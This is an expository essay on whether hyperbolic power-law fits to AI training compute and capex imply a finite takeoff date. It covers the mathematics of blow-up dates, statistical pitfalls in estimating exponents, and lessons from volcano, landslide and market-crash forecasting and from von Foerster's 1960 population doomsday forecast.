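# Whether power-law fits to AI compute and investment imply a finite takeoff date

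## The growth equation and what its exponent decides

Forecasters of artificial intelligence often take a quantity that has grown quickly, such as computing power, spending or a test score, and extend its curve into the future. The simplest curve is an exponential, which grows by the same factor every year and never reaches infinity on any date. Some writers instead fit a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date, and they interpret that date as the moment when AI progress takes off. Both curves come from the same one-line equation with different exponents, and a very small difference in the exponent can determine whether the curve reaches infinity on a finite date.

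Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models (the largest of their time) has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and increasing about 10,000-fold in all. Capital expenditure, or capex, is what companies spend on long-lived assets, which for AI means chips and data centres. Epoch AI puts AI capex at close to $1 trillion a year.

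Takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI itself contributes to it. The essay *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* treats takeoff speed as the pace at which capabilities improve around and beyond the human level. The longer study behind it, for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines takeoff as starting when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ending when AI could automate all of them. Because takeoff defined this way has a duration, a single date cannot fully describe it.

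### The equation and its solution

Let c stand for the quantity, say training compute, and t for time in years. The equation is

dc/dt = k c^p

The left side is the speed of growth, in units of c per year. On the right, k is a constant and p is the exponent, which sets how strongly the size of c affects its own growth. When c doubles, the speed is multiplied by 2^p, so it stays the same if p = 0, doubles if p = 1 and quadruples if p = 2.

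Dividing both sides by c gives the relative growth rate, g = k c^(p − 1). Fivefold growth a year, for example, corresponds to g = ln 5, or about 1.61. When p = 1, the relative rate does not depend on c. As c grows, the rate rises if p is above 1 and falls if p is below 1.

An exponent of one, which gives exponential growth, is special because it is the only value that requires no interaction among the members of a population. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, takes this explanation from Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, whose 1960 paper fitted the growth equation to world population and got a blow-up date of 13 November 2026. If a population is split in two and each half grows at 2% a year with no contact between them, the whole still grows at 2%. With any other exponent, people must affect each other's growth, either by crowding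 each other out (p below one) or by copying each other's inventions (p above one). A forecaster who reports p = 1.1 for compute is therefore committed to a mechanism in which a large stock of compute brings in more new compute per unit than a small one does.

To solve the equation, put everything containing c on one side:

c^(−p) dc = k dt

Then integrate from today, when the level is c₀, to time t. For every p except one this gives

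c^(1 − p) − c₀^(1 − p) = (1 − p) k t

Divide through by c₀^(1 − p), and write g for today's relative growth rate, k c₀^(p − 1). The constants k and c₀ disappear from the right-hand side:

c(t)/c₀ = [1 + (1 − p) g t]^(1/(1 − p))

The factor by which c grows from now on depends on today's growth rate and the exponent, and on nothing else.

At p = 0 the formula reduces to 1 + g t, a straight line: c gains the same amount every year. Between zero and one, c grows as a power of time. An exponent of 0.5 gives a square and 0.9 gives a tenth power. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, goes as far as p = 0.999, where c grows roughly as time to the thousandth power, and even that falls behind an exponential in the end. (With a negative exponent c grows more slowly than a straight line.)

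At p = 1 the formula fails because 1/(1 − p) divides by zero. The growth equation is then dc/c = k dt. Integrating the left side gives a logarithm, so the solution is the ordinary exponential, c(t) = c₀ e^(kt).

When p is above one, the bracket becomes 1 − (p − 1) g t, which shrinks over time. Because the bracket is raised to a negative power, c becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero. This is hyperbolic growth, and the time at which c becomes infinite is the blow-up date, t*, also called a finite-time singularity.

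### The time left

The bracket reaches zero when (p − 1) g t = 1, so the time left from today is

1/((p − 1) g)

For a quantity that grows fivefold a year, the time left before takeoff is 12.4 years with an exponent of 1.05, 6.2 years with 1.1, 1.24 years with 1.5, and 0.62 years (seven and a half months) with 2. The formula depends on p − 1, so small changes in an exponent near one have large effects. Raising the exponent from 1.05 to 1.1 halves the time, while lowering it to 1 means there is no finite takeoff date.

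The formula can be used as a bound when a real process doesn't follow the equation exactly. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) state the bound in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*. If growth is always at least as fast as the power law, with an exponent above one, the blow-up comes no later than the formula's date. If growth never exceeds a power law with an exponent of one or less, there is no blow-up.

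Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, shows how easily this kind of equation produces a date. In the model, human engineers improve AI until it matches them, and then AI takes over the engineering. Kendiukhov measured AI by processor performance, which doubles every 18 months (g of about 0.46), and assumed an exponent of 2 after the handover. The time left at the handover is then 1/g, or about 2.16 years. Allowing ten years for machines to catch up with the brain puts the blow-up around 2030. Kendiukhov rightly offered this as an illustration and a lower bound, since the exponent was not based on any data about AI designing AI. Kendiukhov also concedes that today's growth rate cannot be used to identify the right equation, because for any exponent some value of k reproduces that rate.

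Past growth rates also constrain p, though only loosely, because the formula must not predict a blow-up that would already have happened. *Hyperbolic takeoff*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, starts from a world economy growing at 0.1% a year around 1 CE, which puts the blow-up 1,000/(p − 1) years later. An exponent of 2 would have put it at about the year 1000, and the essay concludes that an exponent above 2 is hard to defend for the world economy.

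### The same start with different exponents

Suppose a forecaster knows today's level and growth rate exactly and is unsure only of the exponent. Growth today is fivefold a year.

| Exponent p | Growth after one year | Growth after five years | Time left before blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.4-fold | 370-fold | no blow-up |
| 1 | 5-fold | 3,100-fold | no blow-up |
| 1.05 | 5.4-fold | 30,000-fold | 12.4 years |
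| 1.1 | 5.8-fold | 12 million-fold | 6.2 years |
| 1.5 | 26-fold | past the date | 1.24 years |
| 2 | past the date | past the date | 0.62 years |

The curves for exponents of 0.9 and 1.1 differ by 30% after one year and by a factor of more than 30,000 after five. An exponent of 1.5 or 2 would be obvious within months, so when a series has looked exponential for years, the dispute is over exponents close to one, which are hard to tell apart from early data.

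Under an exponential, each doubling takes 5.2 months. At p = 1.1, the first doubling takes 5.0 months, the second takes 4.7, and each one after that takes 93% as long as the one before. Because the doubling times shrink by a constant ratio, infinitely many doublings fit into 6.2 years.

Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, have a version that anyone can check by hand. A population of two grows at 2% a year, and its growth rate doubles each time the population does. The first doubling takes 34.65 years, the second 17.33, the third 8.66, and the whole infinite series adds up to 69.3 years. (They hold the rate fixed during each doubling. If it rises smoothly instead, p is 2 and the formula gives 50 years.)

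Sornette and Cauwels also warn that a hyperbola can appear to grow slowly for most of its life, though how slowly depends on the exponent. Halfway to the blow-up date, a curve with p = 2 has only doubled, while one with p = 1.1 has grown about a thousandfold and one with p = 1.05 about a millionfold. An exponent just above one therefore gives a later date but requires enormous growth before it, which leaves more opportunity for real-world limits to take effect first.

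### Other notations for the same exponent

Writers on this subject use half a dozen notations, and the same letter can mean different things. Roodman and *Hyperbolic takeoff* both write the exponent p as 1 + B, so any B above zero gives a blow-up date. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, write it as 1 + φ. Kendiukhov uses n for p, and Ord uses r, but *Hyperbolic takeoff* uses r for the constant called k here.

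Other authors skip the equation and fit its solution to data directly. In terms of the blow-up date, the solution above one is

c(t) = A/(t* − t)^q, with q = 1/(p − 1)

and therefore p = 1 + 1/q. A fitted q of 1 means p = 2, a q of 2 means p = 1.5, and a q of 10 means p = 1.1. The direction is easy to get wrong: a large q looks dramatic on the page and belongs to an exponent close to one.

The exponent p does not depend on units, so counting compute in thousands of FLOP changes k but not p. *Hyperbolic takeoff* notes that the same is true of time. If human history had run a thousand times faster, a fit to it would still give the same B. This makes it possible to compare exponents across quantities as different as population and compute.

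### Growth that outruns every exponential and has no date

In the power-law equation, all growth faster than exponential has a blow-up date, but this isn't true of every growth equation. Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two kinds of growth explosion, and Trammell and Korinek use the same labels in *Economic growth under transformative AI*. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound, but output is finite on every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. The power-law equation can produce only Type II explosions.

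Ord replaces the power law with an arbitrary function of the level, dc/dt = f(c). The time that c needs to climb a small step dc is dc/f(c), the size of the step over the speed. Adding up the steps from today's level all the way to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dc/f(c), from c₀ to ∞

There is a blow-up date if and only if this integral converges, provided f stays above zero as c grows. If f reaches zero, c stops growing. For f = k c^p, the integral converges exactly when p is above one, and the time-left formula gives its value.

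The function f(c) = c log c grows faster than c, so the relative growth rate, log c, rises without limit. But the integral of 1/(c log c) is log(log c), which also grows without limit, so c never reaches infinity in finite time and there is no blow-up date. Substituting u = log c turns the equation into du/dt = u, so u grows exponentially and c grows as the exponential of an exponential, which is faster than any ordinary exponential.

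Ord says such a function would arise if c is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of c, because they learn a little from each other. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form to any power above one because it avoids the infinity, and Roodman notes that a 1988 economic model by Ronald Lee also produces double exponentials. But Ord admits that among smooth equations of this sort, the zone between exponential growth and blow-up is narrow. Raising the logarithm to any power above one, as in c (log c)^1.01, brings back a finite takeoff date. The zone is much wider if the model includes the generation time, which is how long one trip round the feedback loop takes.

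The zone matters for curve fitting because f = k c log c closely resembles a power law over any modest range. Its local exponent, the p that a fit would return at a given level, is 1 + 1/log c. Where c is about 22,000 times its unit, log c is 10 and the local exponent is 1.1. If this curve and a true hyperbola with p = 1.1 both start there at a fivefold annual growth rate, after one year the first has grown 5.7-fold and the hyperbola 5.8-fold, too close for a forecaster with only that year of data to tell them apart. After five years they have grown about 230,000-fold and 12 million-fold. The hyperbola reaches infinity 1.2 years later, while the other curve never does.

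Ord concludes that measurements over a finite range can neither establish nor exclude a blow-up unless the forecaster assumes the form of f beforehand. Whether the integral converges depends on f at all levels up to infinity, and no one has data there. A measured exponent is still some evidence for a blow-up if it is above one, and some evidence against if it is below. This seems right, and it means that the case for a published date depends mostly on the choice of a power law.

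Rising growth rates don't necessarily lead to a singularity, though people also tend to treat them as a sign that one is coming. Ord's counterexample is a measure that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continues, the measure grows as e^(0.05 t²), with t in months. It grows about 1,300-fold in one year and three trillion-fold in two, but it is finite on every date.

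A rising growth rate is not enough to make growth hyperbolic. Under the power law, the reciprocal of the growth rate, 1/g, equals (p − 1)(t* − t), so it falls to zero along a straight line. In Ord's series, the growth rate is 10% in the first month and 20% in the second, which gives reciprocals of 10 and 5. A straight line through those two points reaches zero in the third month, so a hyperbola fitted to them would be infinite by then. The third reciprocal in the series is instead 3.3, followed by 2.5 and 2, and later values keep falling without reaching zero.

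### What modellers mean by infinity

Ord thinks people in the field expect the model to stop matching reality before t*, and he doubts that any of them expect the quantity in it to become infinite. Exponentials also fail eventually. A growing animal population ends up on an S-shaped curve once food runs short, but biologists still use an exponential for the early part. Similarly, a hyperbola could hold only briefly and still cover many orders of magnitude. On this reading, the equation must stop holding before t*, and something it leaves out must take over.

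A few measures can reach infinity. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which becomes infinite when a system's success rate reaches 100%. Compute and money can't grow to infinity, because every unit of compute takes chips and electricity.

The equation does not determine what follows the hyperbolic growth. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) distinguishes two traditions of interpreting a blow-up date. One takes it as evidence that the growth is unsustainable in a finite system, while the other, popular among writers of "big history", takes it as a sign of a transition to something new. Sornette and Cauwels are closer to the first. They treat hyperbolic growth in asset prices as a sign that a bubble is close to its end, and they point to a June 2005 warning that the American housing market would turn by mid-2006, which was followed by a peak in prices early in 2006.

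That was a good prediction, but it is a single example chosen by the people who made it. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* gives a less flattering one. A fit to world output per head placed a singularity in 2005, close enough to the 2008 crash to look like a successful prediction, but the paper attributes the match to coincidence.

Random shocks make the date even less certain. Kendiukhov added them to the equation with exponent 2 and simulated it for 200 periods. The blow-up came after 25 periods without shocks, but with them it came anywhere from 25 to 200, and in some runs it did not come at all. Kendiukhov also found that strong shocks can make a hyperbola look like an exponential.

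A more basic difficulty with reading t* as the date of takeoff is that takeoff can happen without effective compute ever becoming infinite. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The Open Philanthropy study's best guess is that going from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them takes 10,000 times as much of it. If, for illustration, effective compute is growing fivefold a year when that stretch begins, the stretch lasts 9.4 years with an exponent of 0.9, 5.7 years with an exponent of 1, and 3.7 years with an exponent of 1.1. Takeoff finishes in all three cases, but only the exponent of 1.1 gives a blow-up date, which falls two and a half years after takeoff ends.

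## How an exponent and a date are estimated from data

A forecaster estimates the exponent p from a list of levels and dates, such as the training compute of each year's largest model. There are two simple ways to do this, and they can give different estimates from the same data.

### Two ways to fit the equation

One way uses growth rates. Taking logarithms of g = k c^(p − 1) gives

ln g = ln k + (p − 1) ln c

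which is a straight line with slope p − 1. The forecaster computes a growth rate from each pair of neighbouring observations, plots its logarithm against the logarithm of the level, and fits a line. A flat line means exponential growth. A slope of 0.1 means p = 1.1, and the time-left formula turns that into a date.

The other way fits the solved curve, c = A/(t* − t)^q, directly to the levels. In logarithms,

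ln c = ln A − q ln(t* − t)

For any trial value of t*, this is also a straight line, so a computer can try different dates and keep the one with the smallest errors. Roodman suspects that von Foerster's group did a rougher version of this in 1960, choosing the date somewhat informally and then fitting the other parameters by least squares in logarithms.

Fixing the blow-up date before estimating the exponent is risky, because a wrong date distorts the exponent. In *Challenges for forecasting based on accelerating rates of earthquakes at volcanoes*, Bell, Greenhough and colleagues (2011) simulated earthquakes whose daily rate followed the growth equation with an exponent of about 2.4. Their fit recovered 2.4 when given the correct blow-up date. When they removed the last 20 days of data and used the new end of the data as the blow-up date, the fit gave 5.5.

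The two methods make opposite assumptions about randomness. Regressing growth rates treats every level as exact and puts all the randomness into growth, so a bad year leaves the series permanently lower. Fitting the curve treats growth as exact and each observation as an independent miss, so a bad year has no effect on the next. Compute data contain both kinds of error: a chip shortage delays everything after it, while a wrong guess about one model's FLOP affects only that model. (Roodman's own model of world output puts the lasting shocks into the equation itself.)

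The estimate also depends on whether the forecaster measures errors on raw values or on logarithms. Least squares, the usual fitting method, minimises the sum of the squared errors. On raw values, an error of 100 units counts the same wherever it occurs, while on logarithms an error of a given percentage does. For example, if six yearly values grow fivefold each time, from 1 to 3,125, a curve that misses only the last value, by 50%, has a sum of squared errors on raw values about six times that of a curve that gets the last value right and gives zero for the other five. The raw-value fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last point or two. On logarithms all six points count equally, including the early ones, which are often the worst measured.

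Geologists, who use this equation to predict eruptions and landslides, usually take reciprocals. When p = 2, 1/c falls along a straight line that reaches zero at the blow-up date. Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2011), in *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena*, tested this kind of fit on 200 simulated series that all blew up on day 1,000. During the last third of the period, the estimated date was too early in every series.

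The reciprocal causes the bias. If the true value is 10 and the measurements come out at 8 and 12 equally often, the average reciprocal is 0.104 instead of 0.1. At a true value of 100, the same error of 2 has almost no effect. Noise therefore raises the early points more than the late ones, which makes the line steeper and the crossing earlier. Bell and colleagues removed most of the bias with a generalised linear model, which fits the same curve but leaves the errors on their original scale.

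### How an error in the exponent becomes an error in the date

The time left is 1/((p − 1) g), so a small percentage error in p − 1 produces about the same percentage error in the time left. An estimate of 1.1 ± 0.01 sounds accurate to 1%, but the error in p − 1 is 10%. For a quantity that grows fivefold a year (g = 1.61), the ranges are:

| Estimated exponent | Range of p | Time left before blow-up |
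|---|---|---|
| 1.5 ± 0.1 | 1.4 to 1.6 | 1.0 to 1.6 years |
| 1.1 ± 0.01 | 1.09 to 1.11 | 5.6 to 6.9 years |
| 1.1 ± 0.05 | 1.05 to 1.15 | 4.1 to 12.4 years |
| 1.1 ± 0.1 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 3.1 years to never |

With an exponent of 1.1 ± 0.1, the central estimate of the time left is 6.2 years. But if 0.1 is a standard error and the errors are normally distributed, there is about a 16% chance that the exponent is one or less, in which case there is no finite date. That chance makes the average time left infinite. A forecaster can report a median and the probability that there is no date, but it would be wrong to report a date with a symmetrical error bar.

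The precision of p depends heavily on the range of levels in the data. The standard error of the slope is σ/(s√n), where σ is the scatter of ln g around the line, s is the standard deviation of ln c, and n is the number of growth rates. Suppose six growth rates are evenly spaced in ln c and scatter by about 20%. If the levels span a factor of 10, the standard error is 0.10, which is the hopeless case in the table. It falls to 0.05 for a factor of 100 and to 0.026 for a factor of 10,000. But a longer history is also less likely to follow a single equation throughout.

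### How a fit can give a false exponent

Growth rates are calculated from successive levels, so an error in one level distorts two growth rates. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and someone overestimates one model's compute by 20%. Growth then appears to be sixfold in the year before that point and 4.2-fold in the year after. If the forecaster plots each growth rate against the level at the start of the interval, the overestimated level is paired with the growth rate that is too low, which lowers the fitted slope. Plotting against the level at the end of the interval raises the slope. Plotting against the midpoint of the two levels' logarithms mostly cancels the effect.

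Measuring growth over short intervals makes the problem worse. Fivefold growth a year is about 14% a month, so a 20% measurement error can make a month's growth appear negative, and a negative number has no logarithm. Dropping those months leaves the ones in which growth happened to look high.

Mining engineers face the same choice of interval when they calculate a pit wall's speed from its movement. Cabrejo-Liévano (2013), in *Analysis of failures in open pit mines and consideration of the uncertainty*, compared speeds measured over one hour and over 24 hours for 74 collapses. The 24-hour interval filtered out noise and generally showed acceleration sooner, but it also produced most of the failed forecasts, because an average over a long interval is lower than the current speed of an accelerating wall.

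Data on frontier AI often include only record-setting models. A record tends to be above the average for its year, and the gap grows with the number of models. Suppose the natural logarithm of compute scatters around its yearly average with a standard deviation of one. The largest of 10 models will then typically have 4.7 times the compute of an average one, and the largest of 100 will have 12 times. A tenfold increase in the number of models therefore raises the record by a factor of 2.6, even if the average model does not change. A forecaster who refits the curve after each new record always ends the series on a jump, and the estimated date is most sensitive to the last data points.

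A series' growth rate can also rise once and then stay constant. Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* points out that an exponential followed by a faster one curves upward on a log plot much as faster-than-exponential growth does. The essay attributes the change to mainstream investors, who notice AI and invest heavily once it becomes useful enough. Growth could then settle at a higher constant rate, making the series a piecewise exponential.

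A single change in growth rate can make a regression wrongly indicate a finite-time blow-up. Suppose a series doubles every year for five years and then grows fivefold a year for five more. Regressing the ten yearly growth rates on the level at the middle of each year, both in logarithms, gives p = 1.11 with a standard error of 0.02. The exponent is clearly above one by the usual test, and the fitted line puts the blow-up 4.2 years after the last observation. Yet the series has no measurement error, and it will never blow up if it keeps growing fivefold a year.

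The mistake is visible in the growth rates within each half. They are flat for five years, jump, and are flat again, while a hyperbola requires them to keep rising. A forecaster should therefore fit both curves and compare them, with a penalty for the piecewise exponential's extra parameter (it has two rates and a break date, while the hyperbola has a slope and an intercept). With a dozen noisy points, the comparison may be inconclusive. Growth rates can also jump more than once. Roodman describes a model by the economist Robin Hanson that treats two million years of world output as a sum of exponentials, each of which takes over from a slower one. No finite sum of exponentials reaches infinity at a finite date, though Roodman notes that an endless series of such takeovers would.

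A search over dates needs an earliest and a latest date to try, and sometimes the best fit is at one end. If it is at the earliest date, just after the last observation, the final jump in the data controls the estimate. *Critical Ruptures*, which uses acoustic emissions to predict the pressure at which an object will break, treats a best fit at this end as the usual sign of an unreliable prediction. If the best fit is at the latest date, the data are probably close to exponential, because the growth rate of a hyperbola is q/(t* − t), which hardly changes over the period of the data when t* and q are both very large. Widening the search then moves the best fit to a later date, so the published date reflects only the limit chosen for the search.

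Finally, a change of measure can change the exponent without affecting the date. Let y = c^m, for instance the square root of compute (m = 0.5). Then

dy/dt = m k y^(1 + (p − 1)/m)

If compute c has exponent p and current growth rate g, then y = c^m has exponent 1 + (p − 1)/m and growth rate mg. The time left, 1/((p − 1)g), is therefore the same for both. For example, if compute is growing fivefold a year with p = 1.1, its square root has an exponent of 1.2 and its tenth root has an exponent of 2, and all three reach infinity in 6.2 years. An exponent of 2 for one measure of AI and 1.1 for another may therefore describe the same process. A least-squares fit to the logarithms gives the same date for c and y, because ln y is m times ln c. With noisy data, a fit to the raw values generally gives different dates for compute and its square root.

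### Eruptions and landslides

In 1988 the volcanologist Barry Voight proposed that before an eruption, the acceleration of a warning signal, which can be ground movement or a count of earthquakes, is proportional to a power of the signal's speed. This is the growth equation with the signal's speed as c and Voight's exponent α as p. Forecasters interpret the blow-up date as the likely time of the eruption or collapse.

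Intrieri, Carlà and Gigli, in *Forecasting the time of failure of landslides at slope-scale*, collected exponents from dozens of cases. Most are close to 2, which is much easier to distinguish from 1 than 1.1 would be. There is good reason to expect an exponent above 1 in brittle rock, because the stress at a crack's tip increases as the crack lengthens, which makes it grow faster. But the exponent can vary even at one site. At Mount St Helens, Voight got 1.4 from movement on a fault and about 2 from the tilt of the ground. For the Vajont landslide in Italy, the exponent was 1.0 three years before the collapse and 2 shortly before it, so a fit to only the early data would have given exponential growth and no date.

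Earthquake simulations by Bell and colleagues show why this happens. They generated 500 exponential and 500 power-law sequences of 100 earthquakes each and used a standard statistical criterion to choose between the two curves. The choice was correct 90% of the time, but only 70% of the time with 20 earthquakes per sequence. When they removed the last 20 days of a power-law sequence, the criterion slightly favoured the exponential. Among real sequences, the power law did better before the 1989 eruption of Etna, and the exponential did better before an eruption of Mauna Loa and two underground intrusions of magma at Kilauea. Bell and colleagues concluded that predicted eruption times are probably reliable only a short time in advance.

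Forecasts made as the data arrive support this. *Real-time eruption forecasting using the material Failure Forecast Method* (Boué, Lesage and colleagues, 2015) reports accurate dates for explosions at Colima, in Mexico, but only after about 80% of the warning sequence had passed and only when the sequence had a single phase of acceleration. Their follow-up paper, *Performance of the 'material Failure Forecast Method' in real-time situations* (2016), covers 64 sequences from three volcanoes and reports forecasting half of the eruptions in hindsight and 36% in real time. Forecasts that met the paper's two reliability criteria succeeded 83% of the time. These rates are respectable for forecasting a date, but they leave out false alarms because all 64 sequences ended in an eruption.

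*Using volcanic tremor for eruption forecasting at White Island volcano, New Zealand* (2015) does cover false alarms. It simulated forecasts for August 2011 to January 2014, and four of the five small eruptions fell inside a forecast window. The chance of an eruption on a day inside a window was 21%, or 37 times the chance on an ordinary day, but about four in five days inside a window still passed without an eruption. These results probably overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers had tuned it on the same period.

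The method has had some successes on rock slopes. Rose and Hungr, in *Forecasting Potential Slope Failure in Open Pit Mines*, report three large failures predicted between two weeks and three months ahead. The results were worse in Cabrejo-Liévano's broader sample of 74 collapses. In all of them the wall gave way before the fitted line reached zero, since no wall can move infinitely fast, and the forecasts were more often late than early. Cabrejo-Liévano estimates that, even with the one-hour window, one collapse in 20 on the steeper "high walls" would come at least eight and a half hours before the forecast time. (Cabrejo-Liévano worked for a company that sells the monitoring radars, but these results are unfavorable to the method.) This tendency to forecast too late is opposite to the bias from taking reciprocals, so a forecaster can't correct for both by always moving the date the same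 way.

The predicted date can pass without a collapse. On 11 March 2018, radar showed the Marano landslide in Italy speeding up, and the reciprocal of its speed fell along a line that explained 95% of the variation. The line reached zero at about 22:15 that night. Intrieri and colleagues report that the landslide reached its top speed of about 2.3 metres a day at roughly that time, held it, and slowed almost to a stop two days later. They still count this as a dangerous surge, which is reasonable for public safety. But the excellent fit correctly predicted only when the acceleration would end and gave no information about what would follow.

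Some researchers who forecast eruptions and rock slope failures are cautious about giving dates. Bevilacqua and Patra (2020), in *First application of the failure forecast method to the GPS horizontal displacement*, used nine years of ground movement at the Campi Flegrei volcano in Italy to compute a range of failure times, but they call it speculative to read those times as eruption dates. *When is a rock slope going to fail?* concerns an unstable Alpine summit that journalists kept asking about, and it rules out giving a date until a sustained acceleration appears.

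### Market crashes

Didier Sornette, the physicist whose work on bubbles came up earlier, adds oscillations to the hyperbola. The formula for the price P is known as the log-periodic power law:

ln P = A + B(t* − t)^β + C(t* − t)^β cos(ω ln(t* − t) + φ)

Sornette and Cauwels explain that A is the expected log-price at the end of the bubble, B sets the size of the acceleration, and C sets the size of the oscillations, which get shorter as t* approaches. ω determines how quickly the oscillations shorten, and φ shifts them in time. When β is between zero and one, the price stays finite at t* and only its growth rate becomes infinite. The formula has seven adjustable numbers, compared with three for the plain hyperbola, so it can match past prices more easily, and a good match is weaker evidence.

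*Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance*, a paper by proponents of the method, states that, to its authors' knowledge, every major crash after a long bubble in the previous two decades had shown the pattern. That claim leaves open how often the pattern appears without a crash. *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* fits the formula to Hong Kong's Hang Seng index in segments of about a year and a half between 1980 and 1999. It reports nine alarms, of which it counts five to seven as correct and two to four as false. But an alarm counted as correct whether or not t* was close to the actual fall, so the result is evidence that the method detects bubbles, not that it can date their end.

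A less favourable outside test, *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (2010), examined 11 large falls in the same index between 1970 and 2008. Only seven had fitted parameters within the ranges that the proponents had specified after the fact. The paper also rejects the proposed mechanism, though it finds that the formula could have predicted the index's large fall in the global downturn at the end of the period.

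Researchers have also disagreed about what counts as a successful prediction. In 1995 the formula pointed to a crash in Japanese government bonds. Laloux, Potters and colleagues, in *Reply to Johansen's comment*, object that prices slid smoothly instead of crashing, and that in other cases the crash came before the predicted date. *The Nasdaq crash of April 2000*, written by proponents of the method, lists October 1997 as one of two false alarms because the market fell only 7% and soon recovered. But a later paper, which Foresight Institute quotes with approval, includes a bubble ending that month among its correct identifications. The later paper also reports a false-positive rate of 0.2%, though this comes from tests on simulated prices, which don't require anyone to judge whether a 7% fall is a crash.

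*The Nasdaq crash of April 2000* also explains that t* is only the most probable time of a crash and that a bubble may end without one. This is a sensible way to treat the date, but it means that no single miss can refute the theory. Testing the theory would require many predicted dates published in advance and a scoring rule fixed beforehand.

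## World population and the forecast of 13 November 2026

One blow-up date from a power-law fit has now passed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated in *Doomsday* that world population would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Their forecast stayed close to the real population for about three decades. But Statistics Times' *World population*, which uses United Nations projections, puts the population at 8.30 billion in July 2026, growing at 0.83% a year.

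### The fitted curve

The authors, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s. They left out any that they suspected of being copies of another estimate. Least squares then gave them all three constants of the hyperbola, including the date:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The time left is raised to the power q = 0.99, so the exponent p is 1 + 1/0.99, or 2.01. The stated error on q was 0.009, which puts p between 2.00 and 2.02. Because p is so close to 2, doubling the population roughly doubles its percentage growth rate. The population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

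Von Foerster and his coauthors gave the blow-up date an error of 5.5 years either way, from mid-2021 to mid-2032. They could not have calculated the exact day from their figure of 2026.87, because a hundredth of a year is nearly four days and the figure covers 12 to 16 November. The day they named, 13 November, was von Foerster's birthday. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the day a joke that the science doesn't support and points to the error printed in the paper.

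The data span two thousand years, but the last few population estimates largely determined the forecast date. When q is close to 1 and the other constants stay fixed, a 7% error in an estimate moves the forecast date by about 7% of the time between the estimate and that date. That is 5 years for an estimate from the 1950s and 72 years for one from the year 1000.

### Why more people would mean faster growth

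Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply until they compete for food, and then their numbers level off. Von Foerster and his students thought that humans were different because they can communicate, which lets them form coalitions instead of competing, until humanity as a whole is playing a two-person game against nature. A larger coalition may be better at fending off hazards and improving living conditions, so births minus deaths per person should rise with population.

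Von Foerster and colleagues modeled the population's relative growth rate as proportional to N^(1/q), where N is the population, and estimated q from the data. They initially described the dependence on N as weak, but with the fitted value of q, the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to N.

The fit is a weak test of this mechanism, since any process with an exponent of 2 would produce the same curve. The equation also cannot hold at every population size. Run backwards, it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, far earlier than any estimate of when the universe began. The paper notes that the assumption of communication loses its meaning that far back, but it does not apply the same caution to populations larger than any in its data.

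DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, credits von Foerster with correctly assuming that ingenuity would keep the world mostly fed. The weaker assumption was that better living conditions would make the population grow faster. Von Foerster's paper treats the growth rate as a rough reflection of living standards, which doesn't allow for people having fewer children as they become better off.

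### How long the curve held

The equation gives 2.8 billion people for mid-1960, when the actual population was roughly 3 billion. According to *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026), a news report, the equation was more accurate than most demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s. Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the accuracy began to falter around 1993, when the equation gave about 5.6 billion. The two accounts differ by only a year, and the gap between the equation and the real population widened quickly after that. The equation gave 54 billion for mid-2023, when the real population was 8.06 billion, and 480 billion for mid-2026.

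The growth rate had peaked much earlier. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) dates the peak to 1963, at over 2% a year, and puts the rate below 1% by 2020. Statistics Times gives the peak as 2.28%. The fitted curve implies growth of only 1.6% in 1963, so the population was then growing faster than forecast. But the curve's growth rate passed 2.28% in 1983, and the real rate never returned to that level. Growth was therefore slower than forecast by 1983 at the latest. The extra people from the fast years kept the total near the curve for another decade, so the error was not visible in the total until thirty years after the growth rate peaked.

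The reciprocal of the growth rate gives a much earlier warning. When p is 2, it should fall by one year every year, but it rose from 44 years in 1963 to 120 years in 2026.

A forecaster who assumed p = 2 and used the actual growth rate in 1963, the year it peaked, would have put the blow-up in about 2007, well before the start of the published error band. The series looked most explosive that year, just before its growth began to slow. The same calculation today gives a date in the 2140s.

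People began having fewer children. Cohen objects that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, which ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold population at a chosen level, and estimates that this would require roughly halving the birth rate. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, reports that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. Population is still growing because death rates have fallen too.

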